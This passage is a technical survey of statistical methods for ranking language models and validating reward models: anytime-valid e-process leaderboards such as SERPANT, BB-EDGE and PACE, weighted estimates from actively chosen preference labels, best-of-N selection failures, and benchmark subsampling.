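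This requirement is much weaker than those of weighted estimates. The platform doesn't need propensities, an exploration floor or sampling probabilities that converge. It can even choose pairs deterministically, as UCB chooses arms. But the evaluator learns only which of two models wins more of their direct battles, and a pair that the platform never shows remains undecided.

The guarantee depends on what the platform knows about the coming battle when it chooses the pair. Suppose A beats B on 70% of coding prompts and 30% of writing prompts, and visitors send equal numbers of both, so the models are tied over that mix. If the platform reads the prompt first and shows this pair four times as often for coding as for writing, A wins 62% of their battles. A gambler who bets 20% of their current money on A in each battle then typically passes 20 times their starting money after a little over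 100 battles, and the leaderboard falsely declares A better.

The simplest protection is to choose the pair before reading the prompt. A platform that wants to use the prompt can instead scale the stakes in inverse proportion to the pair's propensity on each kind of prompt. Here the gambler would stake 5% on coding battles and 20% on writing battles. Four-fifths of the battles are about coding, where A's margin of wins over losses is 40 points, and one-fifth are about writing, where it is −40 points. With those stakes the expected profit is

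$$0.8\times0.05\times0.4-0.2\times0.20\times0.4=0 .$$

Drift over time causes a similar failure. If A wins 60% of its battles against B in one month and 40% in the next, the models are tied over the two months, but the gambler's wealth will probably pass 20 during the first. Ville's inequality requires the null hypothesis to hold at every step, not just on average. The evaluator can conclude only that A was better during at least part of the period. When a company changes the model behind a name, the evaluator should start a new test with a wealth of 1. If the votes come from an LLM judge, the judge may have changed instead of the model. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) gives anytime-valid methods for attributing drift to the system or to its judge.

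### SERPANT

*Anytime-Valid Inference for Online Ranking of Large Language Models* (Gu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) turns this argument into a ranking method for battles called SERPANT (Sequential E-value Ranking and Pruning via Adaptive Null Testing). SERPANT runs an e-process for each ordered pair of models and declares the first model better than the second when that pair's wealth reaches $M(M-1)/\alpha$, where $M$ is the number of models. For ten models and a 5% error rate, this is the threshold of 1,800 calculated above.

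SERPANT picks the next pair with a tournament-like rule based on past outcomes, which concentrates votes on the models that are hardest and most important to tell apart. Freezing a gambler's wealth doesn't invalidate the inference, so an evaluator can stop showing a pair as soon as its order is settled and collect votes on other pairs instead. The evaluation can also stop early, which Gu and colleagues argue can save a lot of expensive human annotation because nobody has to decide in advance how many votes a closely matched pair needs.

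The result is a partial order, in which some models are established as above or below others and the rest remain unresolved. SERPANT derives rank sets from this order by counting, and groups models into tiers. For example, a model in the third tier has a chain of at least two models above it. Gu and colleagues also extend the method to finding the top $k$ models, which leaves most of the ranking unresolved.

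SERPANT fills in some comparisons by transitivity. If it has established that A beats B and B beats C, it adds that A beats C. This requires no extra votes and adds no error probability if preferences are transitive. But in the earlier three-model cycle, where C beats A, both direct claims would be correct and the added one false. The gamblers don't rely on the Bradley–Terry model, but this step relies on transitivity, which that model implies. A cautious platform could label inferred claims separately from those based on direct battles.

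*Sample Efficient Ranking of Language Models Using Pairwise Comparisons* describes a method for producing a complete ranking instead. The method uses e-processes inside a sorting algorithm that decides which models to compare. It actively chooses the prompts for each comparison and adapts the share of the permitted error allotted to each one.

### Ranking models on shared questions

Many leaderboards have no battles, and every model answers the same questions. The models' scores are then correlated, because several models tend to get the same hard questions wrong. Khosravi and Huo's method, rank confidence sequences, gives each model a set of possible ranks after each question. With probability at least 95%, all the sets contain the models' true ranks at all times, however the scores are correlated.

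The gamblers bet on score differences. If A answers a question correctly and B doesn't, the gambler backing A wins their stake. If only B is right, that gambler loses the stake, and if both are right or both are wrong, nothing changes.

Khosravi and Huo use closed testing. They test whole orderings of the models, with ties allowed, instead of raising the threshold for each pair. If the true ordering is A above B above C, a gambler who bets on B against A, C against A or C against B is unlikely to make a large profit. The method averages the wealth of three gamblers, one for each bet, and permanently discards the ordering once the average reaches 20. It reports only statements that are true in every remaining ordering.

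The method needs no correction for the number of possible orderings, even though there are 13 for three models, 545,835 for eight and over 100 million for ten. Everything the report contains is correct unless the true ordering has been eliminated, and Ville's inequality limits the chance of that to 5%. The method averages the gamblers' wealth because multiplying it would generally be invalid when they are all betting on the same questions.

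Suppose three models are compared, and the wealth is 70 for A against B, 60 for A against C and 60 for C against B. The pairwise correction requires 120 from a single gambler, so it establishes nothing. With the averaging method, the evaluator can still report that A is better than B. Any ordering that puts B level with or above A contradicts the gambler backing A against B. If it also puts C level with or above A, it contradicts the gambler backing A against C. If it puts C below A, then C is also below B, which contradicts the gambler backing C against B. In both cases the wealth against the ordering totals at least $70+60=130$. The method averages over at most six pairs, so the average is at least 21.7. This exceeds the threshold of 20, which rules out every such ordering.

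The transitivity in this argument is harmless, because each model has one mean score and mean scores can't form a cycle.

For a fixed benchmark, the evaluator shuffles the questions once and gives them to every model in that order. The method then accounts for how few questions remain. If A is 30 points ahead of B after 900 of 1,000 questions, B can catch up only by averaging at least 0.3 points more than A over the last 100. A question on which the two models score the same is therefore further evidence for A, and raises the wealth of the gambler staking half by 21%.

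In the simulation with six tied models and 200 looks, the method produced a false claim in 1.6% of runs. Khosravi and Huo also replayed the results of 395 models on six benchmarks of the Open LLM Leaderboard, checking the standings after each 1% of the questions. The table shows what percentage of the real differences between models the method had established.

| Benchmark | Top 20 models, halfway | Top 20 models, end | All 395 models, halfway |
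|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 50% | 99% | 86% |
| HellaSwag | 49% | 96% | 77% |
| GSM8K | 22% | 96% | 78% |
| TruthfulQA | 17% | 82% | 55% |
| WinoGrande | 2% | 85% | 26% |
| ARC-Challenge | 0% | 82% | 48% |

MMLU and HellaSwag each have over 10,000 questions and the other four each have fewer than 1,500, which probably explains most of the difference. Leading models also have similar scores. Among twenty models spread across the whole MMLU ranking, 91% of the differences between models were established by halfway.

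An evaluator can retire a model at any time, using any rule based on the scores so far. The method needed only 6.2% of the full evaluation to identify the top three of the 395 models on MMLU, because most models were obviously not contenders. In a simulation, retiring each model as soon as its top-three status was clear used 22% of the full evaluation, compared with 84% when all models had to continue until every model's status was clear.

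Rank confidence sequences do not work for battles, since a battle gives no separate score for each model. They also don't allow the evaluator to choose questions based on earlier results, and every model still in the evaluation has to answer each question. The list of models must be fixed at the start, which is awkward for a public leaderboard that adds models every week. Fischer and Ramdas (2024) proved in *Admissible online closed testing must employ e-values* that when hypotheses arrive one after another, closed testing has to use an anytime-valid test for every combination of them, so e-processes seem a natural basis for extending the method to models added later.

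### Running the same benchmark many times

A model can also give different answers each time it runs the same benchmark, because it usually samples its words at random. *Anytime-Valid LLM Leaderboards via Benchmark-weighted and Block-Factorized e-Processes* addresses this by comparing models' expected scores on a fixed set of questions, and it lets the evaluator check the results after every complete run. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, 9 of 20 single runs ranked ten models differently from all 20 runs combined. All the reversals were among three closely matched models.

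Two models can tie on the whole benchmark while each is better on part of it. A gambler who stakes more on the part that suits model A will make money even though the models are tied. The BB-EDGE method therefore divides the benchmark into blocks, such as separate dialogues, and makes each stake proportional to the block's size, so that gains on one part cancel losses on another in expectation. The paper proves that no other way of dividing the stakes achieves this for every possible pattern of strengths.

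In the paper's simulation, ten models formed five tied pairs and answered 100 questions up to 100 times. The table gives the percentage of 500 simulations with at least one false claim; the nominal rate is 5%. The SERPANT results are for a version adapted to this task.

| Questions | SERPANT, adapted | Repeated t-tests | BB-EDGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, same gap between models on each | 0.6% | 24.8% | 0% |
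| Related in groups of five | 38.6% | 23.6% | 0% |
| Gap varies by question | 57.4% | 30.2% | 0% |
| Both | 89.6% | 21.2% | 0% |

SERPANT's theory assumes a stream of independent battles, so these results don't show a flaw in it. They do show how quickly an e-process loses its guarantee when its null hypothesis doesn't hold at every step. A repeated set of fixed questions looks a lot like a stream of new ones, and software would accept either.

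BB-EDGE requires repeated runs to be independent, which may not hold if they share a cache, and it requires the blocks within a run to be independent too. An evaluator who doubts that the blocks are independent can treat each run as a single block, but this takes many more runs. In simulations with independent questions and a constant gap, finding the top four models took an average of 75 runs with a single block and 24 with separate blocks. A pilot study reduced this to about 12 runs, not counting the pilot. The pilot picks four candidates, and the main study then tests only the 24 comparisons between a candidate and one of the other six models.

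The paper also explains how to continue when the benchmark gains new questions. Because the new questions change the target, every gambler starts again from a wealth of 1, and the evaluator divides the permitted error among the versions of the benchmark. The first version might use 2.5%, the next 1.25%, and so on. The same method would suit a platform that has to discard votes because a model changed.

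### Asking only whether a model is in the top five

A company choosing five models for its service may not care about their order. For such cases, *Anytime-Valid Model Evaluation with Selective Queries* (Kuang and Xia, November 2026) introduced PACE, a method that can find the top $K$ models or decide whether a particular model is among them.

With 15 models there are 3,003 possible top fives. PACE assigns each candidate top five a gambler who bets against it, and discards the candidate when that gambler's wealth reaches 20. When one candidate is left, PACE returns it. No correction for the number of candidates is needed, because an error can occur only if the true top five is discarded.

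The method is fast because of how each gambler bets. Suppose three models have average scores so far of 0.80, 0.51 and 0.49, and the candidate top two are the first and third. The only comparison that contradicts this candidate is the second model's small lead over the third, so the gambler bets only on the second model outscoring the third on the next question. Rank confidence sequences would average the evidence from that comparison with possibly much weaker evidence from other pairs.

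PACE can also save money by sending each question only to models whose positions are still uncertain. It chooses them based on the remaining candidates and past scores, and can bring a model back if its position becomes uncertain again. To guard against misleading early scores, it sends question $t$ to every model with probability $1/\sqrt t$, which is 10% for the hundredth question.

Kuang and Xia tested PACE on groups of 15 models from the same six benchmarks. The table shows how many fewer questions PACE needed than rank confidence sequences. The last column counts individual answers instead of questions, and compares versions of the two methods that let models skip questions.

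| Task | Fewer questions, all models answering | Fewer answers, models skipping questions |
|---|---|---|
| Find the top five | 41% to 47% | 36% to 38% |
| Decide whether one model is in the top five | 35% to 54% | 46% to 68% |

Part of the saving comes from solving a narrower problem. If the fifth and sixth models are almost tied, finding the exact top five takes a huge number of questions, but deciding whether a clearly better model belongs there still takes few. A user who later wants the full ranking won't get it from a PACE run.

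PACE adaptively chooses which models answer, but not which questions they answer. Its guarantee assumes that each question is a fresh random draw from the same population.

| Method | Data | What earlier results may decide |
|---|---|---|
| SERPANT | Battles | Which pair comes next, and when to stop |
| Rank confidence sequences | Scores on shared questions | When to retire each model, and when to stop |
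| BB-EDGE | Repeated runs of a fixed benchmark | When to stop |
| PACE | Scores on newly drawn questions | Which models answer next, and when to stop |

### What it costs to look at any time

The number of extra battles needed depends on how well the evaluator could have planned. For the model that wins 60% of its battles, the table compares the number of battles needed for a single planned look, which has an 80% chance of detecting the difference, with the average number a gambler needs.

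| Claims covered | One planned look | Betting with the ideal stake | Betting with the five-stake average |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 153 | about 153 | at most 257 |
| 90 | 417 | about 377 | at most 496 |

An evaluator who doesn't know the ideal stake therefore needs up to 68% more battles for a single claim, but only up to 32% more for ninety claims. These are averages, and individual runs vary a lot. By the 153rd battle, about 64% of the runs with the ideal stake have succeeded, compared with 80% under the planned test. The other runs can continue, whereas an evaluator who has already run the planned test cannot simply collect more votes and test again. If A wins 70% of the time instead of 60%, the gambler staking 20% finishes after about 50 battles on average, while the planned test still takes 153. If the models are tied, the gambler will probably never finish, so the evaluator also needs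 to set a maximum number of battles.

Intervals that stay valid while a leaderboard is being watched need more votes to reach the same precision. After 1,000 votes on an even match, an ordinary 95% interval for the win rate extends 3.1 percentage points either way. A standard confidence sequence, tuned to be as narrow as possible at 1,000 votes, extends 4.8 points and would need about 2,400 votes to narrow to 3.1.

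Khosravi and Huo compared their method, rank confidence sequences, with the strongest fixed-sample procedure on six real benchmarks, using a single planned look halfway through the questions. Their method established at least as many differences on five benchmarks and was four percentage points behind on the sixth, TruthfulQA. Fixed-sample methods did better at earlier looks. Rank confidence sequences have the advantage later, partly because they take account of the questions that remain.

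For a leaderboard the size of Arena, testing every pair directly adds more to the number of votes needed than checking the results as votes arrive. Fifty chatbots make 2,450 ordered pairs, so the gambler's money must grow 49,000-fold to reach the threshold. Two models 10 points apart on the chess rating scale split their battles about 51.4% to 48.6%, and even a gambler with the ideal stake would need about 26,000 direct battles to tell them apart. A test with a planned number of battles and the same correction would need about as many. Bradley–Terry scores need fewer because they also use battles against other opponents, but they depend on a model that may be wrong.

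## Validating a reward model on preference pairs chosen for labelling

People's choices between two answers can be used to rank chatbots and to test the reward models that developers use to train a chatbot or select its best reply. The usual test measures how often the reward model gives the higher score to the answer people prefer, across pairs of answers to the same prompt. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) defines this agreement rate, or accuracy, relative to a stated distribution of answer pairs. The distribution matters because a reward model may easily distinguish a good answer from a bad one but still be poor at ordering two good ones.

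Many pairs in a typical pool are easy, and paying people to label them can seem wasteful, so evaluators often choose pairs to which the reward model gives nearly equal scores, or on which several reward models disagree. These labels can be valuable for training. But Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues (2021), in *Active Testing*, warn that testing a model where it is least certain will probably overstate its error, because those cases tend to be harder than average. Adaptive choice can also make results look too good. Examiners sometimes rank essays by comparing two at a time, and Jayasinghe, Walton and colleagues (2026), in *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model*, recount a warning that choosing the pairs adaptively inflates the usual measure of the ranking's reliability.

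### An example with 1,000 labels

Suppose 80% of the pairs in a pool are easy, and people agree with the reward model on 90% of them. The other 20% are hard, and people agree with it on 60% of those. The target, agreement over the whole pool, is $0.8\times0.9+0.2\times0.6=84\%$.

If an evaluator uses half of 1,000 labels on hard pairs, the naive estimate of the reward model's accuracy centres on 75%. The estimate's standard error is about 1.4 percentage points, so the 95% interval almost never contains the true accuracy of 84%.

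Inverse probability weighting (IPW) removes the bias. If a coin toss decides whether each label goes to an easy or a hard pair, an agreement counts as $0.8/0.5=1.6$ on an easy pair and $0.2/0.5=0.4$ on a hard one. The weighted estimate averages the correct 84%, but its standard error is 2.2 points. A uniform random sample of 1,000 pairs would have given 1.16 points, so the evaluator needs 3.7 times as many labels with IPW to get the same precision.

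Most of the variance, 73%, comes from chance differences in how many easy pairs the coin selects. An easy pair adds 1.44 to the total on average, and a hard pair adds 0.24. If the coin selects 520 easy pairs instead of 500, the estimate rises by 2.4 points even though the reward model has not changed.

The evaluator can remove them by averaging the easy and hard pairs separately and combining the two averages in the known proportions of 80% and 20%. This lowers the standard error to 1.16 points, the same as for uniform sampling, so finding hard pairs has not improved precision.

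Half of the labels is too many for the hard pairs. The best split, which the statistician Jerzy Neyman worked out, gives each group labels in proportion to its size times the standard deviation of its outcomes. That is $0.8\times0.30=0.24$ for the easy pairs and $0.2\times0.49=0.098$ for the hard ones, so 29% of the labels should go to hard pairs. The standard error is then 1.07 points, and uniform sampling would need 18% more labels to match it. With 80% of the labels on hard pairs, the standard error would be 1.73 points, much worse than with uniform sampling.

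Correct weights make the estimate right on average under any sampling plan that gives every pair a chance of being labelled, but the plan can still waste most of the labelling budget.

### Estimators for a pool

For a pool of $N$ pairs, the general form of IPW is the Horvitz–Thompson estimator,

$$\hat\theta_{HT}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{s_i}{\pi_i}\,y_i ,$$

where $s_i$ is 1 if the evaluator labels pair $i$ and 0 otherwise, $\pi_i$ is the probability of labelling it, and $y_i$ is 1 if people agree with the reward model. Software often makes a separate random decision for each pair, so even the total number of labels varies. In the example, this would raise the standard error from 2.2 to 3.5 points if the pool is large. Skalnes and Oberst (2026), in *Fixed-Size Active Statistical Inference*, recommend a method that in effect redraws the sample until it has exactly the planned size, with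 the probabilities adjusted so that each pair keeps its intended chance. They prove that in large samples the variance is never higher than with separate decisions.

The stratified estimator divides the pool into groups of similar pairs, as in the example, and computes

$$\hat\theta_{S}=\sum_h\frac{N_h}{N}\,\bar y_h ,$$

where $N_h$ is the size of group $h$ and $\bar y_h$ is the average over its labelled pairs. The evaluator has to draw at random within each group and label at least one pair from every group.

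Both formulas suit a plan fixed in advance. In active testing, the evaluator chooses pairs one at a time and may change the probabilities after every label. No pair comes up twice, so the pool shrinks and ordinary weights no longer fit. Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021), in *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning*, derived weights for this case. If $\ell_m$ is the loss on the $m$th labelled pair (here, 1 for a disagreement and 0 for an agreement), the estimated loss after $M$ labels is

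$$\hat R=\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}v_m\,\ell_m,\qquad v_m=(1-c_m)+c_m\,\frac{u_m}{q_m},$$

where $q_m$ is the probability with which the evaluator chose that pair, $u_m=1/(N-m+1)$ is the probability it would have had in a uniform draw from the pairs still unlabelled, and $c_m=(N-M)/(N-m)$. Under uniform sampling $q_m=u_m$ and every weight is 1. The weights are also all 1 once the evaluator has labelled the whole pool, so the estimate ends at the true value.

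Farquhar and colleagues prove that this estimate is unbiased if every unlabelled pair always has some chance of selection. If some pairs can never be selected, the estimate is too low by their total loss divided by $N$. An evaluator who labelled only hard pairs in the example would get an expected loss of 8% instead of 16% and would report 92% agreement. Without weights, the evaluator would report 60% from the same labels.

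### How strongly to favour uncertain pairs

Kossen and colleagues advise choosing each case in proportion to its expected loss. In the example, easy pairs account for $0.8\times0.1=0.08$ of the expected loss and hard pairs for $0.2\times0.4=0.08$, so half the labels go to hard pairs. Their method also weights disagreements, whereas the earlier calculation weighted agreements. Weighted disagreements have the same average in both groups, so the random split of labels between the groups no longer adds to the standard error. The standard error falls from 2.2 points to 1.16, which is still no better than uniform sampling.

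Sampling in proportion to the loss would be ideal if the evaluator knew each pair's loss beforehand. Ashouritaklimi, Kilian and colleagues (2026) point out in *Prediction-Powered Active Testing* that when the evaluator knows only the probability of a loss, it is better to sample in proportion to the square root of the expected squared loss. A hard pair is then twice as likely to be chosen as an easy one, rather than four times as likely, and a third of the labels go to hard pairs.

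| Labels on hard pairs | Estimate | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 20% on average (uniform sampling) | Naive average | 1.16 |
| 50% on average | IPW, counting agreements | 2.22 |
| 50% on average | IPW, counting disagreements | 1.16 |
| 33% on average | IPW, counting disagreements | 1.09 |
| Exactly 50% | Stratified | 1.16 |
| Exactly 20% | Stratified | 1.10 |
| Exactly 29% | Stratified | 1.07 |

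Most of the available gain comes from fixing the number of labels in each group in proportion to its share of the pool. The best split adds little more and requires knowing how hard the pairs are.

Kossen and colleagues suggest predicting the tested model's errors with a separate model, such as an ensemble of similar models, and updating it as labels arrive. They generally advise against relying on the tested model's own confidence, because the model can be confident when it is wrong. Their advice supports using disagreement among several reward models to choose pairs, provided that the choice is still random and the evaluator records the selection probabilities.

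*Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (2025) found that active testing lowered estimation error by an average of 32% compared with uniform sampling, across four datasets and four models. Active testing performed poorly in one case, where the dataset contained many incorrect labels. Preference data could cause similar trouble because people often disagree even about pairs that look easy. If a pair is a tenth as likely to be chosen as under uniform sampling and the vote goes against the reward model, that vote counts as ten disagreements and moves an estimate from 1,000 labels by one percentage point.

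Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, found the same weakness when models write free-form answers. Weighting each item separately did not beat uniform sampling on any of their four benchmarks, even with a better measure of uncertainty. They then sorted the items into five groups by how much a smaller model's repeated answers varied, and used the stratified estimator. This reduced the mean squared error by up to 28% with 70 labels and saved an average of 22.9% of the labelling budget.

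Their allocation cautiously adds 0.75 to each group's estimated standard deviation. For a yes-or-no outcome, the standard deviation itself can't exceed 0.5, so no item is more than 1.67 times as likely to be chosen as any other. In the reward-model example, this formula would assign 23% of the labels to hard pairs, giving a standard error of 1.08 points. Mildly favouring hard pairs gets nearly all the benefit and does little harm if the predictions are wrong.

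### Adding predictions and prices

Active statistical inference, which Zrnic and Candès (2024), in *Active Statistical Inference*, introduced, uses a model's predictions both to choose the labels and to improve the estimate:

$$\hat\theta=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(f(X_i)+\frac{\xi_i}{\pi(X_i)}\bigl(Y_i-f(X_i)\bigr)\right).$$

For reward-model validation, $f(X_i)$ predicts whether people will agree with the reward model on pair $i$, $\xi_i$ is 1 if the evaluator buys a label, and $\pi(X_i)$ is the probability of buying it. The resulting estimate is the AIPW estimate from bandit experiments, with labels in place of arms. If every pair is equally likely to be labelled, it becomes prediction-powered inference. The best labelling probability is proportional to the square root of the expected squared prediction error, so a pair on which people are divided needs few labels if the predictor captures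 how divided they are and the remaining error is small.

Zrnic and Candès tested the method on a survey about the 2020 American election. It needed over 85% fewer labels than a plain random sample to estimate approval of Joe Biden's messaging, but only about 25% fewer than uniform sampling with the same predictions, so most of the saving came from the predictions. All the methods reached their intended coverage.

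When the predictor was trained on only ten responses, using its uncertainty to choose which items to label could be worse than choosing them uniformly. Retraining it after every 100 new responses fixed this, and for the Biden question it took about 30% fewer labels than uniform sampling. The evaluator may retrain the predictor and change the labelling rule during collection, but the usual confidence interval is valid only if both eventually settle. Zrnic and Candès also mix their rule with uniform sampling, which gives every item a minimum chance of being labelled (an exploration floor).

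*Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (2025) uses data to choose among labelling rules with the same budget, and proves that the estimate remains approximately normal if that choice converges. Ashouritaklimi and colleagues combine model predictions with Farquhar and colleagues' weights. In their tests on tabular and image data, the confidence intervals reached the intended coverage with substantially fewer labels than existing methods.

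These methods take the number of labels as given. Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, instead fix the total budget and ask how often to pay for an expensive rating $H$ when a cheap one, $G$, is available for every item. If every item gets the expensive rating with the same probability, the best probability is

$$p^{*}=\sqrt{\frac{c_g}{c_h}\cdot\frac{\mathrm{MSE}}{\mathrm{Var}(H)-\mathrm{MSE}}} ,$$

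where $c_g$ and $c_h$ are the two prices and MSE is the mean squared difference between the ratings. If MSE is nearly as large as the variance of $H$, the cheap rating is not worth buying.

For example, suppose the expensive rating is an evenly divided human vote with variance 0.25, and an AI judge costs a fiftieth as much and has an MSE of 0.10. The evaluator should buy human votes for 12% of the items, which achieves any given precision at 55% of the cost of using human votes alone. If the cheap rater could only distinguish easy pairs from hard ones in the earlier pool, the saving would be less than 2%.

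When the cheap rater's accuracy varies between items, the evaluator should buy the expensive rating more often for items where the cheap rater's errors are larger. The best probability of buying it is again proportional to the square root of the cheap rater's expected squared error on the item, and items whose expected error exceeds a threshold always get the expensive rating.

Angelopoulos and colleagues tested both rules by estimating how often GPT-4 beat Claude 2.1 on 1,073 Arena prompts. Their expensive rating was the majority verdict of ten evaluations by Gemini 1.5 Flash, so the experiment measured agreement with a language model, not people. The cheap rater was a small model trained on comparisons of other chatbots. To get within a typical error of five percentage points, the active rule needed about 40% of the budget required when using only expensive ratings. On a subset containing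 only the items with the lowest and highest estimated uncertainty, it needed about 50%.

These savings relied on settings taken from other chatbots' comparisons. When the researchers first had to buy 200 expensive ratings to estimate the settings, the improvements were smaller but consistent. On a question-answering task with real human labels, the active rule was only slightly better than buying expensive ratings at a fixed rate. The cheap rater was fairly accurate there, but its stated uncertainty did not vary much. A rule given the cheap rater's true errors often did far better, so the limiting factor was predicting which cheap ratings would be wrong. An evaluator who cannot predict these errors well can still get much of the benefit by buying expensive ratings at a fixed rate.

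### When each round changes the answers

Developers often collect preferences in rounds. They train a reward model on the labels, train the chatbot to score highly on it, and then ask people to compare the new chatbot's answers. Labels from earlier rounds therefore influence which answers the chatbot produces, as well as which pairs people see.

Agreement pooled over all the rounds does not estimate a fixed quantity. If the reward model agrees with people on 84% of the first version's pairs and 70% of the third's, the pooled figure depends on how many labels each round received. Repeating the whole project would also produce a different third version.

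A reward model's agreement with preference labels is still a well-defined target when measured on answers from one named version of the chatbot, over a stated mix of prompts. After training that version, developers can draw a fresh random sample of its answer pairs and compute an ordinary confidence interval, whatever happened in earlier rounds. The reward model must stay unchanged during the test, and its training data must not include the test labels. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* notes that answers in public benchmarks may differ so much from the current chatbot's that the measured accuracy is misleading. To track progress across rounds, evaluators can keep a second, fixed set of pairs and test every reward model on it.

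Reusing old labels for a new version requires overlap: the old version must have been able to produce every pair the new one produces. Each pair's weight is the probability that the new version produces it divided by the probability that the old version did. If 5% of the old version's answers used tables and 50% of the new version's do, a pair with two tables is 100 times as common as before. Only about 25 of 10,000 old pairs contain two tables, but they must represent a quarter of the new pairs. After weighting, the 10,000 old labels give only about as much precision as 360 fresh ones, assuming people judge old and new tables alike.

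Working with the exact text is usually impractical. If the new version makes each of an answer's 200 tokens (word fragments) 5% more likely, the whole answer becomes about 17,000 times more likely. In *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, Sriraman and Block (2026) measure overlap using coverage (unrelated to the coverage of intervals), which is the share of the new version's answers that are at least $M$ times as likely under the new version as under the old. If that share is large for a high $M$, buying new labels is probably cheaper than reusing old ones.

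The intervals that Lu and colleagues derived for bandit-style comparisons of language models suit a different kind of repetition. In their version of the Bradley–Terry model, the probability that people prefer model $j$ to model $i$ on prompt $t$ is

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-X_t^{\top}(\theta_j-\theta_i)}} ,$$

where $X_t$ describes the prompt and each model has its own fixed vector $\theta$. The target survives because earlier votes determine which models meet but don't alter the models. New prompts must also be independent of the past.

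A developer could use this to compare several frozen versions of a chatbot while votes arrive. It doesn't cover a chatbot that retrains on those votes, because that chatbot's $\theta$ changes from round to round. Active statistical inference has a similar limit. Its labelling rule may change, but its items must all come from one population. Jayasinghe and colleagues also assume a fixed list of items when they prove that their scores converge under adaptive pairing, and they rely on random exploration to ensure convergence.

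Rounds also create a selection problem if developers keep a new version only when it tests better than the last. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) considers a change that makes a system worse by exactly one standard error of the test. Such a change passes 16% of the time, and when it passes, it appears to improve the system by 0.53 standard errors on average. Scoring the accepted version on fresh labels removes this bias, as it does for the private variants on Arena.

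### The top answer out of many

Reward models often do more than compare two answers. In best-of-N sampling, a chatbot writes $N$ answers to a prompt and the user gets the one the reward model scores highest. High accuracy on random pairs does not guarantee that this answer is good.

Suppose 1% of a chatbot's answers contain a persuasive error. These are the worst answers, but the reward model scores them highest. It ranks all the others correctly. Its accuracy on random pairs is about 98%, because it is wrong only on pairs that include a persuasive error. But the top-scored of $N$ answers contains such an error whenever any of them does, which happens 15% of the time with 16 answers and 63% with 100. The top-scored of 100 would win only about 37% of comparisons with a randomly chosen answer, so users would be better off without the reward model.

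A less accurate reward model can be safer for picking the best of $N$ answers. If quality and scoring error are independent and normally distributed with the same spread, accuracy on random pairs is only 75%, yet the average quality of the top-scored answer keeps rising as $N$ grows. Safety depends on how the errors behave among the very highest scores, and a random sample of pairs contains few of those scores.

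Sriraman and Block prove that best-of-N selection can achieve the best possible win rate if the reward model has low error on typical pairs and the developer chooses $N$ well. If $N$ is too large, best-of-N starts to select answers whose scores are wrong. They also give a modified method whose performance provably does not decline as $N$ grows.

Some benchmarks partly address this by including more than two answers. In *RewardBench 2* (2025), the reward model must pick the one correct answer out of four, so guessing succeeds 25% of the time instead of 50%. *RMGAP* (2026) reports accuracy on pairs alongside a stricter measure that requires the preferred answer to outscore three others. A reward model that gets each of the three comparisons right 84% of the time could pass the stricter test between 52% and 84% of the time, depending on how its errors overlap. Even these tests are weak evidence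 of how well a reward model picks the best of a hundred answers.

Several studies have looked directly at high-scoring answers:

- *Chasing the Tail* (2025) scored answers with rubrics, which are lists of criteria, and compared the results with a stronger judge's preferences. Among high-quality answers, the rubrics picked the preferred one only 40% to 49% of the time, depending on how the researchers had refined them. Tied scores may explain why this is below 50%.
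- *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) collected 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 combinations of a problem and a chatbot, and scored them with six reward models. Correct answers had higher scores on average, but incorrect ones could dominate the very top. As $N$ grew, the accuracy of the selected answers often levelled off or fell, even though the chance that at least one answer was correct rose quickly.
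- *Whether or Where?* (2026) tested 13 reward models. On a set of programming tasks, one of them selected from 32 answers by Llama 3 8B with an accuracy only 1.1 percentage points below its peak at a smaller $N$. For answers by Claude 3 Haiku, the drop was 17.8 points. The top-scoring wrong answers were polished, not malformed.

The last result means that an $N$ that is safe for one chatbot may be unsafe for another, even with the same reward model and tasks. Evaluators therefore need to test the combination they plan to use.

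Weighting labels on random answers can work in principle. An answer is at most $N$ times as likely to be the top-scored of $N$ as to be drawn at random, so the weights are bounded. But for the best of 64, 10,000 labels on random answers give only about as much precision as 310 labels on top-scored answers.

Labelling the selected answers directly is usually cheaper. For each of 400 randomly chosen prompts, the evaluator could generate $N$ answers, take the highest-scoring one and ask people to compare it with a new random answer from the same chatbot. The win rate has a standard error of at most 2.5 percentage points, and an ordinary confidence interval is valid because the prompts are a random sample. Repeating this for a few values of $N$ would show where selection stops helping.

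The result of a validation test also depends on its judges. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) studies how to choose pairs for training a reward model, and tests the trained model by having it select the best of eight answers. Two other reward models judge its selections. This is a cheap way to compare training methods, but if the judges overrate the same persuasive errors as the tested model, the test will count those errors as successes.

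## Asking a model only some of a benchmark's questions

When a new model comes out, hundreds or thousands of earlier models may have already answered the same benchmark questions. An evaluator can use their results to guess how the new model will do on each question before asking it. The goal is to estimate the score the new model would get on the full set of questions.

Asking fewer questions can save a meaningful amount of money. One full run of HELM, a large collection of benchmarks, can cost \$9,337 in API fees, according to a figure cited in *Efficient Evaluation of LLM Performance with Statistical Guarantees* (Wu, Nair and Candès, 2026). Some questions also require paying a doctor or lawyer to mark the answers.

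### Predicting answers from earlier records

Wu and colleagues start with a table that has a row for each earlier model and a column for each question. They fit a factor model, which gives each model $i$ a short list of numbers $u_i$ and each question $j$ a list $v_j$, and predicts that the model answers correctly with probability

$$\hat p_{ij}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-u_i^{\top}v_j}} .$$

One number might roughly track mathematical skill and another legal knowledge, although what each number means depends on the fit. For a new model, the evaluator keeps the question lists, starts $u$ at the average of the earlier models, and updates it after every answer. A correct answer to a hard algebra question raises the predictions for similar questions.

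The most informative questions are those whose outcomes are hardest to predict. Suppose the records divide 10,000 questions into 6,000 that the new model should get right 95% of the time, 2,000 with a 50% chance and 2,000 with a 5% chance. The predicted score is 68%. As with the reward-model pairs, the best sampling probability is proportional to $\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)}$, so each question in the 50% group is 2.3 times as likely to be sampled as a question in either of the other groups.

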